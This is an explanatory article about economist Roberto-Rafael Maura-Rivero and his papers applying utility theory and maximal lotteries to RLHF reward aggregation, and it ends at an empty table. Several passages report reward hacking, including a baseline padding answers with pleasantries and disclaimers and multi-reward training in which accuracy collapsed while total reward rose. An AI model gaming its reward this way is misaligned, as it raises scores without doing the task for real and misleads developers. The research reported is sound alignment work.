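# Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero: doctoral research at the LSE and work with Google DeepMind on preference aggregation

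## Education, doctoral research and the route to Google DeepMind

Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero is an economist who trained at the London School of Economics (LSE) and studies how developers train language models, the systems that write chatbots' text. He works on preference aggregation, which means turning many people's differing preferences into one collective choice, or into one signal that a model can learn from. Two of his papers from January 2025 apply older economic theories to language models: utility theory, which represents what a person wants by a number, and social choice theory, which compares voting rules. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) pass the scores for qualities such as harmlessness through a curve from economics before adding them up. In *Jackpot! Alignment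 as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the voting rule implicit in standard training with one that can spread its choice over several answers. He also wrote a 2026 paper on EGGROLL-IPO with Jakob Foerster and others.

The older of his two profile pages on the LSE website, *Roberto Maura-Rivero*, lists a BSc in Mathematics (2018) and a BA in Business (2020) from the University of Barcelona, and an undergraduate exchange year at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. It also lists two jobs, without dates. In JP Morgan's technology department, he applied machine-learning tools, including neural networks and natural language processing software, for the investment banking division. At the Bank of Spain, he used neural networks to predict credit defaults. Of these items, only the language software is related to his later subject,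 and the connection is slight.

The first firm date for Maura-Rivero's doctorate is 2023, when Fundación Rafael del Pino's *Rafael del Pino Excellence Fellows 2023* listed him as one of twelve grant holders, in his case for a PhD in economics at LSE. The foundation awards these grants by competition. Its call for 2026-27, in the Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid (2026), offers up to 20 grants to students of Spanish nationality.

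Maura-Rivero's listed fields changed between his two LSE profiles. The older one lists econometrics, machine learning and asset pricing, and describes an interest in neural networks for causal inference (working out what causes what), especially where the data have very many variables, as in finance. In the newer one, LSE's *Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero* as it stood in January 2026, asset pricing has been replaced by microeconomics, the part of the discipline that includes utility theory. Neither profile mentions alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. The older profile also names Taisuke Otsu and Yike Wang, who may well be his supervisors, but it doesn't state their roles.

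His last documented position, in the January 2026 profile, is as a doctoral candidate on the 2025-26 job market, the yearly round in which new economists apply for posts.

The record of his move into alignment consists of an internship and some acknowledgements. Both papers of January 2025 list his affiliations as LSE and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) took the reward paper, under the same title, to the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop in Cyprus in May 2026, with a footnote to his name reading "Work done during an internship at Google DeepMind." The footnote gives no dates, but the internship must have begun by January 2025, when the paper was already public. The DeepMind address on the 2026 version therefore does not show that he held a post there in 2026.

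In the acknowledgements, Maura-Rivero and his colleagues thank members of DeepMind's VOICES and multi-agent teams, and six people by name, for discussions early in the project. This is evidence that they talked to both teams, but not that Maura-Rivero belonged to either. Two of the six, Marc Lanctot and Kate Larson, are his co-authors on *Jackpot!*, so more people were involved in both papers than the author lists suggest. Maura-Rivero separately thanks the Rafael del Pino Foundation for its support during his PhD.

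Francesco Visin of Google DeepMind is the only co-author on both papers. The other co-authors on the reward paper are Roma Patel, also of Google DeepMind, and Chirag Nagpal of Google Research in Mountain View, California. The 2026 version lists Nagpal and Maura-Rivero as core contributors. The other co-authors on *Jackpot!* are Lanctot, of Google DeepMind, and Larson, of both Google DeepMind and the University of Waterloo in Canada.

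Some of Maura-Rivero's collaborators had worked with voting theory and reward curves before their joint papers with him came out. Lanctot and Larson co-wrote *Evaluating Agents Using Social Choice Theory* in 2023, and Nagpal co-wrote a 2024 paper, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, which also reshaped rewards before combining them, but with a different curve. The joint papers cite this earlier work, so their reference lists don't support crediting the economics to Maura-Rivero and the machine learning to Google. There is no record of who proposed what within each collaboration.

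### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Both papers aim to repair reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model learned from human comparisons. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), RLHF was still the typical way to fit language models to human preferences in mid-2026. A survey from the same summer, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), divides such methods into the AI system, the source of feedback, and a proxy that models the feedback for learning. In RLHF the proxy is the reward model, and most of the economics applies to that model.

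The first of the procedure's three steps is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model pretrained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and train it further on text that people have written or annotated to show the desired behaviour. The other two steps build on the resulting model.

Next comes the reward model, which gives an answer a number meant to predict how much people would like it. People do not supply these numbers themselves. They look at two answers to the same prompt x and pick one. Call the answer they prefer y⁺ and the other y⁻. To get from picks to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, the idea behind Elo ratings in chess. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

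P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores the chance is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of the reward model so as to make the following loss as small as possible, where E stands for the average over all the comparisons in the data:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))]

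A comparison contributes about 0.13 to the average if the reward model puts the answer that a person preferred two points ahead, and about 2.13 if it puts that answer two points behind, so a confident mistake raises the average considerably.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged, and the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. In an appendix to *Jackpot!*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the slope of the loss for a single pair of answers, a and b, is the share of people the model predicts will prefer a minus the share who actually do. Training stops changing the gap when the two shares are equal. The gap therefore measures how far people agree but not how much they care. If 60 percent of the comparisons favour a, the gap for that pair alone settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether the 60 percent like a slightly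 better or cannot stand b.

In the last step developers train the language model itself. At this stage they call it the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would end up putting all its probability on whatever the reward model scores highest. That might be a strange answer unlike anything in the comparison data, where the score means very little. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

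E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here π is the policy, π_start is the starting model, λ is the weight of the penalty and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate the divergence, the probability the policy gives to an answer is divided by the probability the starting model gave it, and the logarithm of the result is averaged over the policy's own answers. For an answer that has become ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set λ at 0.2 in the reward paper, so such an answer loses about 0.46 points of its reward.

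*Jackpot!* is among the papers that criticise the penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that it leaves the policy at a midpoint between the highest-scoring answer and a pretrained model that only predicts text and is not guaranteed to be aligned. The objection is strongest when the starting model is a raw pretrained one. After supervised fine-tuning, the model has seen examples of the behaviour people want, so staying close to it is less arbitrary. In their experiments, they skip the fine-tuning step and start the penalty's weight at zero. This isolates the effect of the reward, but they acknowledge that it also makes the policy more extreme than it would be if a developer kept the penalty.

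### Where the pipeline has to aggregate

An answer can be good in one respect and bad in another. Developers therefore often train several reward models, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, however, and the common practice is to take a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Adding the scores with equal weights gives an answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness the same total as one that scores 0 for both. This is especially odd because, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a gap in scores reflects agreement among raters. If the reward models predict that 73 percent of people would find one answer to a prompt more helpful than another, and that 73 percent would find it more harmful, the two gaps are one point each in opposite directions. They cancel whether the harm is a rude remark or a recipe for poison.

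The reward paper does this kind of aggregation by applying a curve to each score before adding them up. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change how a plain sum ranks the answers, but it can change the ranking if the curve treats scores above a threshold differently from scores below it. Somebody therefore has to decide where to put the threshold on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

RLHF also has to aggregate preferences across people who disagree. This happens earlier, in the reward model, and is harder to see because nobody writes down a formula for it. Developers pool comparisons from many people and fit a single score to all of them. In *Jackpot!*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize current approaches for modelling differences among raters as noise, when they may be real disagreement. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot distinguish the two. One hundred people who each choose a over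 b six times out of ten produce the same data, on average, as sixty who always choose a and forty who always choose b.

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a reward gap of 0.41 and λ at 0.2, answer a becomes about 7.6 times as probable as b, or roughly 88 percent to 12. With λ at 1, the split would be 60 to 40, as in the population. As λ approaches zero, the probability of a approaches one. The penalty weight λ, which developers choose to keep the policy from drifting, therefore also determines how often the minority's answer appears. The best outcome surely depends on the prompt, since a divided public may be a good reason to vary the answer to a question of taste but not to a question of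 arithmetic.

The curve in the reward paper doesn't address this, because it is applied to scores that already pool the raters. The arithmetic also becomes more complicated with three or more answers. There may then be no single set of scores that matches the shares for every pair, so the reward model has to fit a compromise. That compromise works as a voting rule, which Maura-Rivero, Lanctot, Visin and Larson set out to replace.

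## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness with a utility curve

In the reward paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to adding rewards up because a high helpfulness score can hide a dangerously low harmlessness score. In their example, a user writes from a county jail to ask about common methods of escape. One answer recommends destroying the building and the awful people in it, while another mentions a broken window and warns of harm. Both answers receive the same total in their illustration. Their second objection is that a sum gives as much credit for making an already helpful answer slightly more helpful as for making a dangerous answer slightly less dangerous, so training may focus on the improvements that matter least.

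Still, a plain sum is simple, has no parameters beyond the weights, and gives rankings that don't depend on the arbitrary zero of each reward. A developer who worries about harm can also give harmlessness a larger weight. But that weight applies equally along the whole scale, and Maura-Rivero and his co-authors want changes in harmlessness to count for more at the low end than at the high end.

### From bread to rewards

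Their curve comes from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about utility functions, which turn amounts of a good into satisfaction. They use bread to explain the four conditions:

- More bread always gives more utility.
- Each extra piece adds less than the piece before it.
- As the amount of bread grows without limit, the utility of another piece falls to zero.
- As the amount shrinks towards nothing, the utility of another piece grows without limit.

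The constant relative risk aversion function is a standard function that meets all four whenever γ is above zero:

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) for γ ≠ 1, and U(C) = ln C for γ = 1

C is the amount of the good, and γ controls how quickly the curve flattens. At γ = 0, the curve is a straight line. At γ = 1, going from one loaf to two adds as much utility as going from 50 to 100.

Rewards differ from bread in that they can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. A developer may also want to choose where "too low" begins. The Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) therefore joins two pieces at a threshold τ, the lowest score that counts as satisfactory:

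IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ
IRT(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

Below the threshold τ, the penalty β sets how steeply the result falls, and above it, γ sets how quickly the result flattens. Both pieces equal zero at τ, so the curve has no jump there.

Because of the added 1, the formula uses the economists' function only where C is above 1. A straight line replaces the very steep stretch near C = 0, so the IRT does not meet the fourth condition, infinite marginal utility at zero. With β at 2, each further point of harm lowers the score by two points, however bad the answer already is.

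Suppose a developer applies the curve to harmlessness only, with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. One answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. Without the transformation, both total 1. With it, the first scores 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1 and the second 0.5 + ln 1.5, or about 0.91. If the weight on the drift penalty is 0.2, as in the experiments, the policy that exactly maximises the objective would multiply the starting model's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by about 14,000. Under the plain sum, those odds would not change. Helpfulness can still make up for harm, but the first answer would need a helpfulness score of about 4.9, rather than 3, to match the second.

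When the curve is applied, the arbitrary choice of zero can reverse the result. If the harmlessness model had scored every answer to this prompt three points higher, the plain sums would still tie, at 4. After the transformation, however, the more harmful first answer would win, scoring 3 + ln 2, or 3.69, against 0.5 + ln 4.5, or 2.00, for the second.

### The experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the curve on Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They used a supervised fine-tuned version of it as the basis for the policy and both reward models. The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, in which people had compared two final answers to the same conversation. The researchers trained the reward models on half of each set's training data, less 2,000 validation examples, and then trained the policy on the other half of the helpfulness set. The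 policy was therefore not trained on any prompts from the harmlessness set before the harmlessness test.

Maura-Rivero and his co-authors transformed only the harmlessness reward, to reduce harm without losing helpfulness. The baseline was an unweighted sum of the two raw rewards. They tried 24 combinations of β, γ and τ and kept the one with the highest average win rate on the validation data (β = 2, γ = 1, τ = 0). A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared the two policies' answers to about 2,000 test prompts from each set, without human raters.

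Excluding ties, the judge preferred the IRT model in 75 percent of the harmlessness comparisons and 52 percent of the helpfulness ones. But 55 percent of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the IRT model won only about 34 percent of the total and lost about 11 percent. On helpfulness, 19 percent were ties, and it won about 42 percent and lost about 39 percent. The IRT model was therefore clearly better on harmlessness and about even on helpfulness, at least for this pair of trained models.

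They also switched off parts of the curve in turn. The table gives the results on the test data, along with a run from their appendix in which the formula only adds a constant to the helpfulness scores.

| Change to the reward | Harmlessness win rate, ties excluded | Helpfulness win rate, ties excluded | Harmlessness, ties as half a win | Helpfulness, ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen curve on harmlessness (β = 2, γ = 1, τ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
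| Same, without the extra penalty (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Same, without the flattening (γ = 0) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three points added to every helpfulness score | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Without the flattening, the model does worse on harmlessness and better on helpfulness. The average of the two win rates falls slightly, from 0.635 to 0.625. If ties count as half a win, it rises slightly, from 0.565 to 0.58. So the diminishing returns, the part of the method that draws most on economics, add little overall. Without them, the utility curve is two straight lines that meet at zero, with harm below zero counting double. The comparison doesn't include a plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness, which would have been an obvious alternative.

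Removing the extra penalty has a much larger effect, lowering the helpfulness win rate to 0.07. Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute this to "punting", meaning that the model dodges the question. This is puzzling because one would expect the model to dodge less often than the baseline. With β at 1, the curve is nowhere steeper than the plain sum, so the model never gains more from harmlessness than the baseline does, and it gains less at scores above zero.

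The last row of the table suggests the most likely explanation, which is that training runs with the same goal can differ by about as much as the reported gain. When γ is 0 and β is 1, the IRT only subtracts τ from every score, so such a run should match the baseline, apart from chance and perhaps some disturbance early in training. But the model trained with three extra points on every helpfulness score had win rates of 0.75 and 0.52 against the baseline, the same as the chosen curve. Three more runs shifted the harmlessness scores by a constant, and their harmlessness win rates were 0.47, 0.66 and 0.67. The paper's standard errors, about 0.01, are too small to reflect such differences, and the paper reports no repeated runs of the same setting.

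The sample answers do show that something was wrong with the baseline. Its response to a question about hot dog toppings contains pleasantries, a smiley and a notice that it is not a doctor. The IRT model's response suggests onions and garlic powder. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the baseline's habits as reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. The IRT model's answers are more responsive, though not always right. One gives the name of Suzanne Somers's character in *Three's Company* as Cindy instead of Chrissy. Such a flawed baseline is also easy to beat, which is another reason to compare the IRT model with a better-tuned sum.

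The limits they acknowledge include the small model and the sensitivity to parameters. They expect the benefit to hold for larger models, but leave testing that and finding better ways to choose τ to future research. In their results, raising τ from 0 to 5 while keeping β at 2 and γ at 1 cuts the helpfulness win rate from 0.52 to 0.09. The 2026 workshop version keeps the same tables and adds a discussion of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats goals separately. It presents the IRT as a way to get part of that approach's benefit within a standard pipeline.

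### Earlier and later reward transformations

Nagpal had already worked on a curve of much the same shape. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from probability instead of utility. They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and replace each reward with the logarithm of that probability:

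u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward is close to a straight line well below the reference score and flattens above it. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, adding the transformed rewards favours answers that are likely to be good on both. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has a 45 percent chance on one and a 99 percent chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total. The chance of being good on both is 81 percent for the first answer and about 45 percent for the second, so the transformed sum is higher for the first.

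The two methods differ most in how they set the threshold. Wang and colleagues set a separate reference for each prompt. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of how high such scores tend to be. They also tried a fixed reference of zero, which gave worse results than the raw reward, and called any fixed constant "fundamentally not meaningful" because rewards can shift from prompt to prompt. The IRT experiment uses such a constant, τ = 0. Maura-Rivero and colleagues seem to regard their single, empirically chosen threshold as more principled and scalable. It takes less computation, but the per-prompt reference is better justified in principle, as the worked example above shows.

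The 2024 comparison was also more demanding. Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of the plain sum and reported the best. When they used a language model as judge, they showed it each pair of answers in both orders. Their transformed sum beat the weighted one at every tested distance from the starting model.

Later researchers have tested the 2024 curve, with mixed results. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worked with a single reward and concluded that a shaped reward should have fixed bounds, rise quickly at first and then level off. The IRT does not have fixed bounds, since its logarithm has no upper limit and its line below τ has no lower limit. Fu and Zhao's method, a sigmoid of the gap between an answer's reward and a reference answer's, won 70.8 percent of comparisons against the starting model on a standard benchmark, after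 correction for length. The 2024 curve won 47.6 percent and the raw reward 0.1 percent. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum won 67.0 percent, so much of the benefit may come from controlling the size of the reward, whichever curve is used. *CSPF* (2026), on judging answers that have no checkable solution, also uses the 2024 curve as a baseline. No other group appears to have published a test of the IRT.

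Later papers support the criticism of plain sums more than they support this particular remedy. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model was trained on equally weighted rewards for correct answers, format and length. Over five training steps, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while its accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. *C-MORAL* (2026) reports a similar failure in molecule design, where optimising a plain average cut a similarity score from 0.58 to 0.35 and non-linear combinations largely restored it.

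Other researchers have changed how the rewards are combined. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of formulas from social choice theory that includes the weighted sum. *GDPO* (2026) puts each reward on a common scale before adding, so that a reward with large values doesn't dominate the others. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which one party commits first and another responds. Its shaped rewards also depend on how likely the starting model was to give each answer, a factor the IRT leaves out.

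Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, make nearly the same complaint as the reward paper and replace the average with a soft minimum. With M rewards on a common scale, Z₁ to Z_M, an answer receives

A = −(1/k) ln[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M]

The soft minimum is close to the average when k is near zero and close to the lowest score when k is very large. Scores of 2 and −1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, but with k at 2 the first pair gives about −0.65 and the second gives 0.5. In five training runs per setting, the largest model averaged 0.254 on a medical benchmark with the soft minimum, against 0.207 with the method from *GDPO*. But Montero and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for plain sums. At each run's best checkpoint, a weighted sum nearly matched the soft minimum on the two smaller models (0.179 against 0.180 and 0.213 against 0.214), so a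 developer who can tell when to stop training may lose little by using one. By the end of training, the weighted sum had fallen to 0.064 and 0.035, while the soft minimum still scored about 0.15.

A curve of this kind can do little for rewards that only record a pass or a fail. Such a reward has two values, so transforming it only changes its weight. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove for a simplified model of training that any rule that treats two such rewards alike, and gives credit for earning either one, ends up favouring the one that is easier to earn. In one of their examples, a model rewarded equally for being right and being brief gives a wrong eight-token answer to a remainder problem. The theorem doesn't cover a curve on one reward alone, because that treats the two differently. However, Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the easier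 reward only delayed the collapse. Their remedy rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. On a four-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 0.220 to 0.581. The IRT could not reproduce that rule, because it transforms each reward separately and then adds them, so the credit for brevity cannot depend on whether the answer is right.

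## Replacing RLHF's implicit voting rule with maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot!*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot, Visin and Larson treat the way a reward model pools people's comparisons as an election. The possible answers to a prompt are the candidates, the people who compare them are the voters, and the policy is the result. Maura-Rivero and his coauthors argue that RLHF uses a poor voting rule, and that a better one, maximal lotteries, has existed since the 1960s.

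### The Borda count inside the reward model

The rule they object to is the Borda count, which scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons with other options it wins across all voters. With three options, that means two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. The link to RLHF comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, who proved that the usual Bradley-Terry loss produces a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda counts. When the loss is as low as it can go, every answer a satisfies

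Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, and the sums run over all the other answers. The right side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters, and the left side is the reward model's prediction of it. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores and the counts must come in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

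Maura-Rivero and colleagues show how Borda count can go wrong, using an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. All five people prefer red to green, and two prefer red to blue, so red's Borda count is 7. Three people prefer blue to each of the other colours, so blue gets 6. Green gets 2. Red wins, although three people put blue first. Blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options.

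Solving the equation above for this example gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 percent of people would choose red over blue, when 60 percent would choose blue. Its predictions for the other two pairs are also off by 18 percentage points, but the error reverses the majority only for red and blue.

One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, so whether red is a mistake depends on whether a majority ought to decide. The survey also shows that the result depends on how developers collect the data. If some answers come up for comparison more often than others, an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. By that formula, red leads only if green makes up more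 than a fifth of the answers drawn. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model, which produces Copeland's rule instead. This rule counts how many head-to-head majorities an option wins. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so the criticism in *Jackpot!* doesn't apply to those developers in this example.

Green never comes close to winning, but removing it changes the result, and blue beats red by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and his co-authors present this as a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the requirement that the collective choice between two options not depend on how people rank a third. Strictly speaking, IIA keeps the list of options fixed and varies the rankings, but the Borda count fails that test too. If the two people who like red best move green from second place to last, blue gets 8 points and red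 still gets 7, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Xu and colleagues had argued in 2023 that RLHF does satisfy IIA, and that this is a defect. In an appendix, Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that the name refers to two different properties. Xu's group used the one from Duncan Luce's work on individual choice, which requires the ratio between the chances of choosing two options to stay the same when a third becomes available. Suppose people choose "dog" and "cat" equally often, and then "feline" is added. If the ratio of "dog" to "cat" has to stay at one to one, and people choose "cat" and "feline" equally often, each word is chosen a third of the time. The share for "dog" has fallen from a half to a third because a synonym for "cat" was added. So RLHF can satisfy Luce's condition and still violate the one from voting theory.

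### How a maximal lottery works

The replacement is the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin M(a, b) is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if

Σ_a Σ_b p(a) M(a, b) q(b) ≥ 0 for every lottery q

This is also the solution of a game. Two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice, and the player whose option has the majority collects the margin from the other. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. In the colour example, the margins of the row over the column are:

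| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | −5 | −1 | 0 |

A player who always names blue never loses, and anyone who sometimes names another colour loses to that player on average. The maximal lottery therefore gives blue a probability of 1. Red's large win over green, which decided the Borda count, does not affect this result.

Things are more interesting when majorities go round in a circle. Suppose two of nine voters rank three answers in the order a, b, c, four in the order b, c, a, and three in the order c, a, b. Then a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 5. Any single answer loses to another, so the lottery has to make the expected margin zero against each of them:

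against a: 5p(c) − p(b) = 0
against b: p(a) − 3p(c) = 0
against c: 3p(b) − 5p(a) = 0

The lottery picks a with probability 3/9, b with 5/9 and c with 1/9. Each probability is proportional to the margin between the other two answers. Under the Borda count, b and c tie for first with 10 points and a has 7. The lottery still gives c the lowest probability, because c's big win is over a, and a player who relied on c would keep losing to b.

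A maximal lottery does not assign probabilities in proportion to support. In the five-person example, it never returns red, whereas a random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that person's first choice, would return red 40 percent of the time and blue 60 percent.

Lanctot and Larson had already used this rule to compare AI agents, which helps explain the collaboration. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) treated each task as a voter that ranks the agents, so race times and game scores don't have to be converted to a common scale. Of the nine voting methods they compared, only maximal lotteries returned Condorcet winners, withstood near-copies of a candidate, and kept a winner on which two separate groups of voters agreed. Copies can distort Elo ratings. In their example, A beats C 90 percent of the time, but Elo predicts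 only 63 percent when the pool contains ten copies of a third agent. Language models raise the same problem because one answer can appear in any number of paraphrases. Lanctot also worked on *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), which ranks agents to contradict as few of the recorded comparisons as possible. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses that method with each game as a voter. Maximal lotteries have had a more mixed reception in this field. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that they can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users.

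### The equivalence with Nash learning

It is infeasible to list every possible answer to a prompt and solve for the lottery directly, so *Jackpot!* proposes using Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against the strongest opposing policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues introduced NLHF in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. A preference model can represent a cycle in which a is preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. No set of reward scores can do this, because a would have to score higher than itself.

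The theorem in *Jackpot!* is that the maximal lottery solves

max over π, min over π′ of Σ_a Σ_b π(a) W(a, b) π′(b)

where W(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b plus half the share who are indifferent. This is the appendix's version, since the formula in the main text has a misprint. The proof is short. With n voters, the margin divided by n is the share who prefer a minus the share who prefer b. Those two shares and the indifferent share add up to one, so

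M(a, b) / n = 2W(a, b) − 1

For blue against red, W is 0.6, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 is 0.2, the margin of 1 divided by 5 voters. Because each policy's probabilities add up to one, subtracting 1 from every entry lowers the expected payoff by 1 whatever the players do. Doubling the payoffs and subtracting a constant doesn't change the best way to play, so the two games have the same solution.

Real data rarely record indifference, because raters have to pick one answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore assume that indifferent raters choose each answer half the time, which makes the recorded choices equal to W. They consider this reasonable if developers randomise the order of the two answers. Suppose 38 percent of people prefer a, 42 percent prefer b and 20 percent have no preference. If the indifferent raters pick at random, b correctly wins with 52 percent. But if a always comes first and they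 always pick the first answer, a wins with 58 percent. The difference from the original NLHF is smaller than the paper suggests, since Munos and colleagues already require the two preference probabilities for a pair to add up to one. A harder problem, which the paper includes in its limitations section, is whether choices between two texts reveal what a person prefers at all.

The identification was not entirely new either. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already trained policies towards a "minimax winner", which they define by the same game and trace to the same scholars, Kreweras and Fishburn. *Jackpot!* adds the treatment of ties and a fuller argument from voting theory for this solution. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, credit *Jackpot!* and separate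 work by Liu and colleagues with showing that NLHF returns the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They also show that this holds even if the preference model misjudges the size of every majority, provided that it gets the direction right and treats an answer as tied with itself.

The equivalence is exact only when there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, as *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) makes explicit. Munos and colleagues include such a penalty in their practical algorithm, so the criticism in *Jackpot!* that the penalty leaves an RLHF policy halfway to an unaligned model also applies to NLHF.

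### What Arrow's axioms require here

*Jackpot!* claims that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking cannot satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and respect unanimous preferences unless one person dictates the result. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) avoided this impossibility by letting the rule compare lotteries as well as single options. They proved that exactly one such rule satisfies IIA, respects unanimity and treats all voters alike, and that the outcome it ranks highest is the maximal lottery.

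Brandl and Brandt's result requires at least five options and a rule that can handle a wide range of preferences over them. Each voter's preferences among lotteries must be continuous (tiny changes in probability don't reverse them), convex (mixing lotteries preserves them) and symmetric, a more technical condition. Neither voters nor society need have transitive preferences among lotteries, so someone may prefer p to q, q to r, and r to p. The appendix to *Jackpot!* lists continuity, convexity and symmetry, but leaves the rest under "other technical assumptions". This understates the importance of giving up transitivity, which makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. Brandl and Brandt defend giving it up on the grounds that consistent choice doesn't require it.

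More important for language models, Brandl and Brandt prove that the axioms require a voter to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to return the better option. Someone who ranks A above B above C must prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to the certainty of B, however bad C is. If A is excellent medical advice, B is sound advice and C is dangerous, few people would take that gamble. This preference also fits poorly with the reward paper, whose curve gives extra weight to low scores. For voters who instead maximise expected utility, the axioms can hold only if each voter sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

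Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a voting rule doesn't account for how much people care. A college-admissions assistant learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information would help a minority a great deal and inconvenience the majority only slightly. The example is meant as a criticism of the Borda count, but a maximal lottery would also always omit the information if the only options were to include it or omit it.

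### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the argument on the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, using a single prompt that asks for its favourite colour. For each imaginary population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by picking two colours and a voter at random and recording which colour the voter preferred. They trained one copy on a reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained another with self-play preference optimisation, a method from Swamy and colleagues, who had tested it on simulated control tasks. In self-play, the policy produces several answers, and the reward for each is the average share of voters who prefer it to the others.

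| Population | RLHF policy | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
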